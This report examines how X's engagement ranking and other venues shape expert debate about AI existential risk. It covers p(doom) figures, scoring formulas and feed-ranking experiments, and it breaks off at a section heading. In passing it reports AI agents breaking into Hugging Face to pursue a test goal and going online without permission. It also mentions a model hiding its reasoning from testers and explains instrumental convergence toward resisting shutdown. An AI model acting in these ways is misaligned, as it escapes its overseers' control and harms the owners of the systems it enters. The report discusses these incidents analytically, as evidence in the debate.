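# Social media and the quality of expert debate about AI risk

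## Where experts argue about AI risk, and what a technical debate needs

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could one day kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future. Much of this disagreement plays out in public on X, the social network called Twitter until 2023. In *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, an article for the news site Axios, Fischer and Mills (2026) describe X as a platform where the people making AI news also debate and explain it, often before other media cover it. Lab staff announce models there, researchers share and argue over papers, and people announce their resignations. Jacob Coxon's thread about leaving the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 drew over 100 million views. Chief executives also post on X. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account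 in July 2026 with a post in favour of open models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta returned to an account he had left mostly idle.

A magazine column from January, *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026), calls the entire AI industry addicted to X. Scientists and critics debate on the platform whether larger models will keep improving, and gain fans as they do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, teases products, needles competitors and tries to be funny. Influencers take new papers out of context to get attention.

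These are journalists' impressions and not counts, but there is some evidence that researchers find the platform hard to leave. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, a number of scholars opened accounts on Mastodon, a rival network with no single owner. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) tracked a sample of these early adopters and found that about 80% were still posting on Twitter after 1 November 2023, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of giving up a large following. X matters to the debate about AI risk because of who uses it, although AI specialists are a tiny part of its users, as Fischer and Mills point out, and Meta's competing network Threads had more daily mobile users in January 2026 (141.5 million against 125 million).

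Experts also argue about AI risk outside X. Wu (2026), in *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*, reports that Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind a few days after Coxon's thread, published his warning on LinkedIn as well as X. Some of the older exchanges took place on Facebook, and Chinese researchers have their own platforms. The Free Press, an American news site, ran essays on the danger by Niall Ferguson and Daniel Kokotajlo and then, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, an attack on the AI safety movement by Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir as a deliberate counterweight. Universities host talks, podcasters host debates, forecasters hold tournaments, and some experts meet privately. A single dispute can move through several of these venues. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*,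 says that some of the psychologist Steven Pinker's social media posts annoyed him into proposing a public debate. Pinker replied with an open letter, Alexander answered with his own, and in November Pinker continued the argument in the magazine Quillette with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

### The terms

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Chughtai's post raises both possibilities. He feared systems that would escape human control and cause "the permanent disempowerment or death of humanity" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*).

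A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to such a catastrophe. Speakers often leave the event and the time span undefined, and reporters can blur them further. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said on the BBC that 10% was a reasonable figure for extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*. That same week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, gave an estimate of more than 10%. Fischer and Mills report it as the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* describes it as the chance of extinction from misaligned AI "within the decade", which leaves out extinction through deliberate misuse and might mean by 2030. Free Press Journal, reporting what seems to be the same statement, refers to "catastrophic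 harm" with no date, which could include an event that killed a million people, while the other two versions cover only extinction.

Better wording would not resolve the disagreement, though. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered one fixed survey question. The middle 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts' estimates vary far more, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) differ from specialists by roughly a factor of ten. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself, since they learned from much the same text.

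Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A program that designs bridges and a program that trades shares would each fail at its task if someone turned it off, so each has a reason to prevent that. The thesis is important to arguments that AI could cause human extinction because it does not require anyone to build a malicious machine. Its supporters can cite a July 2026 incident, recounted in the newsletter Big Technology, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face as a means to a goal in a test. But the incident involved only one kind of goal, so it does not show that agents with very different goals would seek the same means.

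Engagement ranking orders a feed by how likely the user is predicted to like, reply to, repost or dwell on each post. It can place a joke that thousands of people repost above a correction that a dozen specialists read carefully. For this reason, *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), a study of posts about AI and job losses, separates visibility from reach. Anyone can look up either side of an argument on X, but likes, reposts and quotes determine how widely each side spreads.

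Context collapse occurs when one post reaches several audiences at once (colleagues, rivals, journalists, strangers) who read it by different conventions. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be, "to put it dramatically", as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Xiaohongshu overwhelmingly supported him, while ChinaTalk's English-language *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* called the comparison abhorrent.

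A crux is a claim in a disagreement that would change one side's conclusion if that side changed its mind about it. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a camp of "paradigm skeptics" who hold that language models lack basic components of intelligence and that present harms therefore deserve more attention than extinction. A skeptic who came to believe that such models would acquire the missing components would lose the main reason for putting present harms first.

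### Five tests

A technical debate ought to leave the people in it, and the people watching, knowing more about where the two sides differ and why. Five tests make that concrete enough to apply to a social network, a stage or a seminar room:

1. The claims are precise enough to be wrong.
2. Each side answers the argument that the other side made.
3. The participants find the crux.
4. Corrections reach the people who saw the error.
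5. Someone changes an estimate for a stated reason.

The list is a standard for judging venues, not a finding, and a reader could reasonably want to add to it. A venue can do well on one test and badly on another.

A testable forecast needs a clearly defined event and a probability as well as a date. Business Today reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI agents could take over the internet within six months. Because of the word "could", the absence of a takeover by March 2027 would not prove the warning wrong. A testable version would name an event, such as agents running a given share of the world's servers against their owners' wishes, and give its probability. Even then, a single outcome would refute only a forecast close to 0% or 100%. Testing probabilities in between takes a series of forecasts, to check whether events the forecaster gave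 a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

Speakers can also seem to respond to an argument without answering it. Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, name two ways people in the AI industry do this. In premediation, speakers shift from a present complaint to the future and belittle the complaint. In preclusion, they grant that the problem exists and present the industry as best suited to solve it. Neither response addresses whether anyone should build the system at all, if that was the critic's question. People who warn of catastrophe can dodge too, for instance by responding to doubts about the evidence with a reminder of how much is at stake.

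Finding the crux may be more feasible than the volume of argument suggests. *Why They Disagree* (2025) paired chains of reasoning that reach optimistic conclusions about existential risk with chains that reach pessimistic ones. It excluded pairs in which both chains came from the same speaker, which left 9,182. The analysis identified 19,499 points of divergence in these pairs and classed 12,761 of them as roots, so two opposed arguments diverge at about 1.4 basic points on average. A root divergence is not necessarily a crux, however, because a speaker might concede it and keep the conclusion on other grounds.

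A correction is useful to the extent that it reaches the people who saw the error. Suppose 500,000 people see a misreading of a paper and 600,000 see the correction, but only 20,000 see both. Then 96% of the people who saw the misreading have not seen the correction, even though the correction reached more people overall.

One way to look for changed estimates is to ask the same people the same question twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, asking about the size of the risk, their confidence and the priority the problem deserves. Such a survey can detect changes in listeners' views. In a debate between experts, it is also useful to know whether the speakers changed their estimates. The reasons people give for changing matter too, because people drift toward whoever is more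 charming or more numerous.

### Reach and public accountability

Social media can also give ideas reach, and it can provide public accountability when people with power over the technology state their positions on the record, where outsiders can hold them to what they said. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared over 8,000 machine learning papers that influencers tweeted between 2018 and 2023 with control papers matched on nine characteristics. The tweeted papers had median citation counts two to three times higher. Some of that gap may exist because influencers chose papers that would have done well anyway, which matching can reduce but not rule out. As an example of accountability, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a November 2026 post that people could lose control of self-improving AI. The same day, a congresswoman and a senator cited such warnings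 in calls for action, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Neither good implies that anyone has answered an argument, and both can conflict with the five tests. A scientist who knows that legislators and investors are reading has a reason not to concede a point. The same scientist may concede it readily in private, but then the public can't hold them to it. Social media also doesn't give everyone with a good argument the same reach. *Analyzing Social Media Engagement of Computer Science Conferences* (2025) cites earlier research on Twitter discussion around four academic conferences, which found that newcomers took little part in three of them and received even less attention.

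### Why a dangerous technology is harder to debate

Nobody can settle an argument about extinction the way engineers often settle one about safety, by testing a thing until it breaks. Waiting does not help much either. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2036 at 10%, and another puts it at 1%. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does not, the first expert will have given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99. An observer who initially trusted them equally should then give the first expert a weight of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 0.48, which is a drop of about two percentage points after ten years of waiting.

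Experts therefore argue over indirect evidence, such as accidents, laboratory tests and trends in what models can do, and over how relevant each is to the catastrophe. Big Technology treats the Hugging Face break-in as a glimpse of the danger but dismisses any percentage given for the chance of extinction as guesswork that only looks like mathematics. It seems right that such numbers have no track record behind them, but the criticism goes too far if it means they are useless. A stated 10% at least lets a listener compare two speakers and ask each what would change the figure.

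Companies hold some of the best stand-ins. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a public radio guide to the factions, recounts several incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, in which their agents went online without permission. Outsiders depended heavily on what the companies chose to release. Employees who argue from unpublished results cannot show them, so their opponents cannot check them. Commenting on Zeteo's list of lab staff who had backed Coxon's warning, one reader asked where the specifics were and whether the staff had all signed non-disclosure agreements.

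Other evidence would be unsafe to publish. Business Today reports that Anthropic identified more than five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 of people using its Claude models to support the development of biological weapons, though there wasn't enough evidence to prove that they meant to carry out an attack. A sceptic might reasonably ask how much the models had helped, but a full answer could come close to a set of instructions.

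Many of the speakers also have money or careers at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when the warnings of September 2026 came out, and Business Today reports that the call for a slowdown led investors to sell AI-related holdings. TPR notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund for pro-AI candidates with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Huang, who opposes a slowdown, sells AI chips. People who warn about AI can also benefit from doing so. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that this does not invalidate what they say. Speaking out also carries risks for them. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers on Zeteo's list, wondered whether his post would "get me into (more) trouble".

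The argument easily shifts from AI systems to the people talking about them. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes accounts on X that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and he replies that industry insiders and political groups are behind much of the accusation. Johnston is himself a partisan, though he grants that well-funded groups also promote the case for risk. Both sides may be right about the other's funding. A motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but people can argue for weeks about who paid whom without discussing whether the systems are dangerous. The money at stake also makes it harder to change an estimate in public. A chief executive whose estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 20% in the weeks before a share sale would have to consult lawyers before posting it.

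## Theory: what ranking by engagement should do to an argument

A social feed shows each reader a tiny part of what other people post. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, explained in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so a wealth of information makes attention scarce. The average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Far more people than that post about AI each day, so a researcher's post reaches a reader only by taking the place of another post. Whoever sets the rule for choosing posts influences which arguments people see, and X has published much of its rule.

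### How X scores a post

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, describes what happens when someone opens the app. X's system gathers a few thousand candidate posts from accounts the reader follows and from strangers. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that the reader will do each of about sixty things, such as like it, reply, copy the link or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that X has chosen, adds up the results, makes some adjustments, sorts the posts and shows the reader about 35 of them.

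The core of the method was the same in 2023, when Twitter became the first major platform to publish such a formula. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X's weights multiply predictions about what a single reader will do, not counts of what other people have done. In August 2026 X gave a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5, and many users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are far rarer than likes, as JOPR points out, so X needs a large weight for the prediction of a report to affect the order at all.

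Two hypothetical posts discuss a new paper in which a model hid its reasoning from testers. In the first, a researcher writes that the result slightly raises her estimate of the risk, but only in the setting the paper tested, and names the replication that would raise it further. In the second, a researcher writes that anyone who still isn't worried has stopped reading papers. The table lists invented predictions for a typical reader beside X's weights. The 2023 weights come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (likes, reposts and replies), Social Media Today (replies that the author engages with) and Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* (the penalties). The August 2026 weights come from Social Media Today, except for the weight on time spent and the higher reply weight between mutual followers, which JOPR found in the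 code.

| What the reader might do | Careful post | Taunt | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 4% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 0.3% | 3% | 13.5 | 5 (20 between mutual followers) |
| Reply, and the author engages with it | 0.1% | 0.5% | 75 | not listed |
| Copy the link | 0.2% | 0.1% | not listed | 20 |
| Spend time on the post | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | none | 0.004 per second |
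| Tap "not interested" | 0.05% | 0.3% | −74 | −43 |
| Report | 0% | 0.01% | −369 | −234 |

Under the 2023 weights, the careful post scores 0.10 and the taunt 0.54. Replies add 0.78 to the taunt's score, and the two penalties subtract only 0.26. Under the August 2026 weights, the careful post still scores 0.10, but the taunt scores 0.05. The largest cause of the taunt's drop is that the August list has no separate weight for replies that the author engages with, which had added 0.38. Cutting the weight of an ordinary reply from 13.5 to 5 takes off another 0.26. But halving the chance of a "not interested" tap on the taunt, from 0.3% to 0.15%, would raise its score to 0.12 and put it ahead again.

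The order changes again if the reader and the author follow each other. X then raises the reply weight for original posts from 5 to 20, and the careful post scores 0.14 against 0.50 for the taunt. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the boost in August 2026, after a study found that the feed amplified posts at odds with users' stated values. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke people into angry replies), and that boosting it for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. He also called it a "15x boost", but JOPR found that X adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. The boost could work differently among experts, because two researchers who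 have argued for years may well follow each other, and X's system would treat them as friends.

X has kept changing the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on a release from late 2026, Peter Mick found that the "not interested" penalty had risen in four steps since August, from 43.2 to 55.72. The release also checks for a label that Grok, X's AI system, puts on posts that push people to reply. X says these posts get no points for predicted replies. With that label and the August weights, the taunt would score −0.10. Mick couldn't confirm that X had started withholding those points, and the label would help only when Grok recognises a taunt as bait.

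So ranking by engagement doesn't always favour the taunt. The result depends on weights that X adjusts every few weeks and on predictions that outsiders can't inspect. Narayanan notes that Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them, because publishing these would violate users' privacy. X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Also, a post that scores five times as high as another goes above it in the feed, but it may get twice or twenty times as many readers.

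### Which experts a reader would see

Ranking can distort a debate even if nobody taunts anyone and every expert posts an honest estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 experts hold five different views of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that an expert with the middle view has a 2% chance of being widely read, and that this chance triples with each step away from the middle.

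| Estimate of the risk | Experts | Chance of a wide readership | Widely read experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18% | 18 |
| 3% | 250 | 6% | 15 |
| 10% | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 30% | 250 | 6% | 15 |
| 90% | 100 | 18% | 18 |

The average estimate across all the experts is 20.4%, but among the 72 who are widely read it is 30.5%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, rises from 25.6 to 36.0 percentage points. Only a fifth of all the experts hold one of the two extreme views, compared with half of the widely read ones. Experts who give an estimate of 10% are the largest group, making up 30% of the profession but only 8% of the visible debate.

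The median, the estimate with as many experts above it as below, stays at 10%. This depends on alarming and dismissive estimates gaining attention equally. If only alarming estimates gain readers, so that everyone at 10% or below has a 2% chance of being seen, the visible average is 47% and the median 30%. If only dismissive estimates gain readers, the visible average drops to just under 10% and the median to 3%. The same 1,000 experts could therefore seem despairing or fairly relaxed, and a reader could not tell from the feed which estimates it favored and would need to ask the experts who seldom post.

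This pattern could also have causes other than an algorithm. People with extreme views may post more, and reporters may quote them more often. To attribute the pattern to ranking, a researcher would have to compare ranked feeds with unranked ones.

### Scores and the speaker's aims

The argument so far has assumed that experts don't change how they post, but they can see how each post did and adjust the next one. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, argues that scores such as likes, reposts and follower counts change what people are trying to do when they talk. People come to a conversation to inform, to persuade, to make friends or to work out what is true, and it's often hard to tell whether they have succeeded. Scores are clear at once. Much of the pleasure of a game comes from that kind of clarity, but a person has to care about the score to enjoy it.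 Nguyen thinks people who defend game-like design miss that it motivates people by giving them a different goal, rather than simply adding motivation to what they were already doing.

He calls the lasting version of this "value capture". A person starts with values that are rich and hard to express, enters a setting that presents a simplified and usually numerical version of them, and comes to be guided by that version instead. One example is someone who takes up exercise for their health and ends up caring only about their step count. Another would be a safety researcher who joins X to explain a result and ends up choosing which results to explain by how well they will do there.

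Nguyen has three objections to the possible defence that likes are a fair measure because each reader gives them for their own reasons and the total adds up many people's values. A like records a first impression, so a post that changes someone's mind three weeks later gets no credit for it. The total also counts how many people liked a post, but not how much it affected them. He compares it with the film site Rotten Tomatoes, where a film that every critic finds slightly above average scores 100%, while a film that half the critics find brilliant and half find baffling scores 50%. Even if every like were accurate, authors who chased likes would all be trying to please the same crowd, and would lose the variety of motives that, he argues, helps a group work things out.

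The second objection seems the most important for a technical debate. A post that leads one engineer at an AI company to redesign a safety test may do more good than a post that amuses 10,000 people, but the amusing post gets far more engagement.

Nguyen also considers the defence that people use the scores as a rough guide, as a runner uses mileage to gauge fitness. He replies that a rough guide needs adjusting when it stops tracking the real aim, and users can't change what the platform counts. This reply is less convincing for experts than for most users. Experts have colleagues, referees and employers who judge them by other standards, and a researcher who sees that she has lost her field's respect over a popular thread has a reason to stop writing such threads. (Nguyen would answer that some of those standards are scores too, since his examples of scores include citation rates.) He grants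 that Twitter only invites people to change their aims, so his argument identifies a pressure but doesn't establish how many experts give in to it.

Even if only a minority of people on X post whatever gets the most engagement, for fun, they could do damage, because most readers there take posts as sincere claims and would be misled. Jokes that readers take literally can also mislead them, even when the poster means no harm.

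### Conceding and correcting in public

Suppose a researcher claims that a test showed a model deceiving its users, and a critic then finds a bug in the test. If she withdraws the claim on X, perhaps 200 specialists will think better of her, but another 200,000 people may see the withdrawal only in a rival's screenshot, with a caption about invented dangers. Her allies may also be annoyed. In a seminar, most of the audience would be specialists who understand which claims she has withdrawn and which she still holds. On a feed, criticism from strangers arrives within hours, while respect from people she already knows builds slowly. If she cares at all what the strangers think, saying nothing looks safer.

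Conceding a point is harder in front of a hostile audience, so someone who does it there probably means it, whereas a polite "fair point" in a seminar may mean very little. If the theory is right, concessions on X will be rare, and readers should take them seriously.

A reply is the natural place to correct someone else's post, but JOPR's reading of the August 2026 code suggests that X's system handicaps replies in two ways. It multiplies their scores by 0.75, even when the reader follows the person who wrote them. And when several posts from one conversation qualify for a reader's feed, it keeps only the highest-scoring one. Suppose the careful post in the first example is a reply correcting the taunt, and the reader and both writers all follow each other. The bonus for mutual followers applies only to original posts, so the correction would score 0.07 against the taunt's 0.50, and the system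 would drop it. Readers may still find the correction if they open the taunt, but they will miss it if they read the taunt in their feed and scroll on.

A critic can avoid both handicaps by posting the correction separately, and it may then reach many people. But the formula does not direct it to those who saw the error. An author who corrects her own mistake in a new post is subject to another rule, which limits how much of a feed one person can fill. If both posts qualify for the same feed, the rule cuts the lower score to 62.5% of its value.

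### How talk about existential risk can fail

Individual exchanges can go badly without harming discussion of the subject as a whole, but the wider discussion can fail too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), lists the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. One is that people fail to assess and address the risk because they have trouble communicating about it, and the paper describes four ways this could happen.

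*Alarmism.* If people raise too many alarms that later prove unreasonable, others stop listening. The example of the 1,000 experts suggests that a feed could cause this without changing the experts' views. Experts who put the risk at 90% make up a tenth of the profession but a quarter of those who are widely read, so the public hears more of the predictions that are most likely to look foolish later.

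Arguments about the risk could become tied to political ideologies, as arguments about climate change have. Critch and Krueger cite research arguing that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. That bias would be the opposite of the one that attention produces, but the two need not cancel out. A debate could have cautious experts who understate their estimates and a small group of outspoken experts who get most of the readers.

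Researchers may stop collaborating on safety if they come to think that sharing their work could spread dangerous knowledge. A public feed makes this more likely because a researcher cannot limit a post to the few people who could use it.

If planning for powerful AI reminds people of exciting science fiction, they may take it less seriously than it deserves. A post that sounds like a film plot probably gets more reposts than one about test design.

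Their discussion of these failures doesn't mention feeds, and it lists possibilities without measuring them. Its practical suggestion is to monitor whether AI researchers feel comfortable sharing their honest views with each other and the public, and whether public opinion about the risk matches expert opinion.

### The case for open feeds

There is also a good theoretical argument that open feeds improve a technical debate. It starts from how restricted publishing was before them. *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, a philosophy paper whose title contradicts Nguyen's thesis, opens with the journalist A. J. Liebling's 1960 quip that only the owners of a press had freedom of the press. Nguyen himself grants that a small number of media companies controlled access to a mass audience before Twitter democratized it.

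For AI risk, the old gatekeepers were also the editors and conference committees of computer science. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and that much of the thinking on the subject was informal. They attributed this partly to computer scientists not being in the habit of writing about the possible harms of their own work. Scientists would have discussed this risk much less if they had discussed only what journals would publish. Social media also helps skeptics, because an outsider who thinks a famous laboratory's warning is nonsense can say so without an editor's approval.

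Open feeds could also be better than peer review at finding errors. If three referees each have a 30% chance of noticing a mistake in a paper, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If 5,000 people on X read the paper's main claim and each has only a 0.1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and it may take hours rather than months. This calculation assumes that readers notice mistakes independently, which isn't quite true, and it leaves out false alarms. If one reader in 200 sees a mistake that isn't there, there will be about 25 false corrections alongside about five real ones. Someone still has to sort them, and ranking by engagement favours the ones that are most fun to read.

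People who disagree about AI risk often work in different institutions and read different journals, but on X they can question each other directly. The ranking formula may help. In 2023 Twitter gave its largest positive weight, 75, to a reply that the author then engaged with, which rewarded exchanges over announcements. But the weight was the same whether the author was answering an argument or an insult. JOPR also found that X's system can lift a little-seen post by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a stranger's feed. A feed limited to accounts the reader already follows would never show that post.

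Both theories appeal to diversity. Nguyen worries that scores make everyone's motives alike, while a defender of open feeds would point to the far wider range of participants. Both could be right, and the net effect on the argument would then depend on whether the similar motives or the wider participation had the larger effect.

### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

Each theory is compatible with fast replies, heated exchanges and a few very famous participants, so observing these on X does not show which theory is right. Comparing the same people, or the same claims, under different conditions would provide more useful evidence.

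If ranking distorts the range of opinion, readers should see more extreme estimates than the same population of experts gives in a confidential survey, and the gap should be smaller in a chronological feed. If open criticism works well, extreme estimates with weak reasons should lose readers as critics answer them, and the gap should shrink over the months even in a ranked feed.

If Nguyen's argument is right, individual authors should write more taunts after one does unusually well, and the effect should weaken if the platform hides engagement counts. The rival theory predicts that authors become more careful after critics catch them in a mistake. Both effects might occur in the same person, so a researcher could test for them on the same set of accounts.

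The theories differ over what happens after someone finds an error. The case for open feeds requires that most of the people who saw the error also see the correction, or at least that the error stops spreading. The theory of scarce attention predicts that the audiences for the error and the correction barely overlap. How quickly someone finds the error is a poor test of the theories, because a critic of feeds can agree that it takes an hour.

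If direct contact improves debate, experts who argue often on X should get better at stating their opponents' view in terms the opponents accept, and should do this better than colleagues who stay off the platform. If the exchanges are mostly a performance, those experts should do no better, and they should concede points in private that they refuse to concede online.

The claim that feeds remove the gatekeepers is also testable. Specialists could rate a set of posts without seeing who wrote them, and researchers could check whether the ratings or the authors' follower counts better predict how many people saw each post. If follower counts predict nearly all of the variation in reach, newcomers can publish without anyone's permission but still can't reach many readers.

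## Experiments that changed what people saw in their feeds

Researchers can test how feed ranking affects people by changing it for a randomly chosen group and comparing them with the rest. Researchers outside the platforms do this with browser extensions that volunteers install, which reorder a feed before it appears on the screen. The main studies recruited ordinary Americans and asked about political parties, so they apply to AI researchers only by analogy.

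### Moving hostile posts down, and up

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, a browser extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts to other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

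The main outcome was affective polarization, or dislike of the people on the other side rather than disagreement with their views. Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more, but a survey the day after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

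Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. The results are more credible because two separate experiments each moved people in the predicted direction, and because 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the extension moved an average of 85 posts a day down each treated person's feed in one experiment and inserted only 11 in the other. Adding a few hostile posts may do as much harm as moving many down does good, or the estimates may be too rough to tell.

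The experiment found no significant change in likes, reposts or time on X. However, people reposted 0.46% of posts when the extension moved hostile ones down, compared with 0.74% in the control group. Chance could explain that difference, but losing a third of all reposts would matter to X if the effect were real.

### Five alternative rankers

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger and longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. The extension altered what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The table's third column shows an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about being friends with people from the other party. Its unit is the standard deviation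 (SD), which describes how much scores typically vary between people.

| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarization | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant | |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD | More trust in people generally |
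| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives acted against type | Not significant | Worse experience of the platforms |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant | Less time on X |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's topics from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD | Worse experience of the platforms |

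Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of partisan dislike to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmth toward their own. Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences overall. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

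Stray and colleagues had named ten outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive but only about a 1% chance of three or more. The rankers therefore probably had some effect, though the effect on polarization is very small. Stray and colleagues expect it to be larger if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because the extension could not change feeds on people's phones and because people would start writing more constructive posts to get readers. People might also learn to write posts that a classifier rates as constructive when they are not.

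### What engagement ranking selects

An audit compares what two rankings would have shown the same person, without changing the person's feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter with 806 users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking chose for each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all these posts in random order.

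The engagement ranking chose posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological feed (both by 0.24 SD). Among political posts, the biggest difference was that authors expressed more anger (0.75 SD). Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked posts (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side. When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see posts like these, users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall but liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones.

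A platform could rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten posts that each user rated highest. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. This would be bad for a technical debate, because a researcher who asked for fewer irritating posts might lose the critics whose arguments she most needs to answer. However, the simulation had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, and a platform with thousands might find civil critics.

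Other audits suggest that ranking can amplify posts from both allies and opponents. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, 51 far-left users saw posts by far-left accounts they followed amplified by about 22%, with a wide margin of error (5% to 43%). Researchers who compared the ranked and followed-accounts feeds of 715 Americans found that ranking amplified posts at odds with users' values, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. That finding prompted Bier's comments on ragebait. A feed could do both by promoting like-minded accounts among those a person follows and adding strangers who annoy them. Since X keeps changing its ranking weights, these audits describe earlier versions of the feed.

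### Switching ranking off, and on

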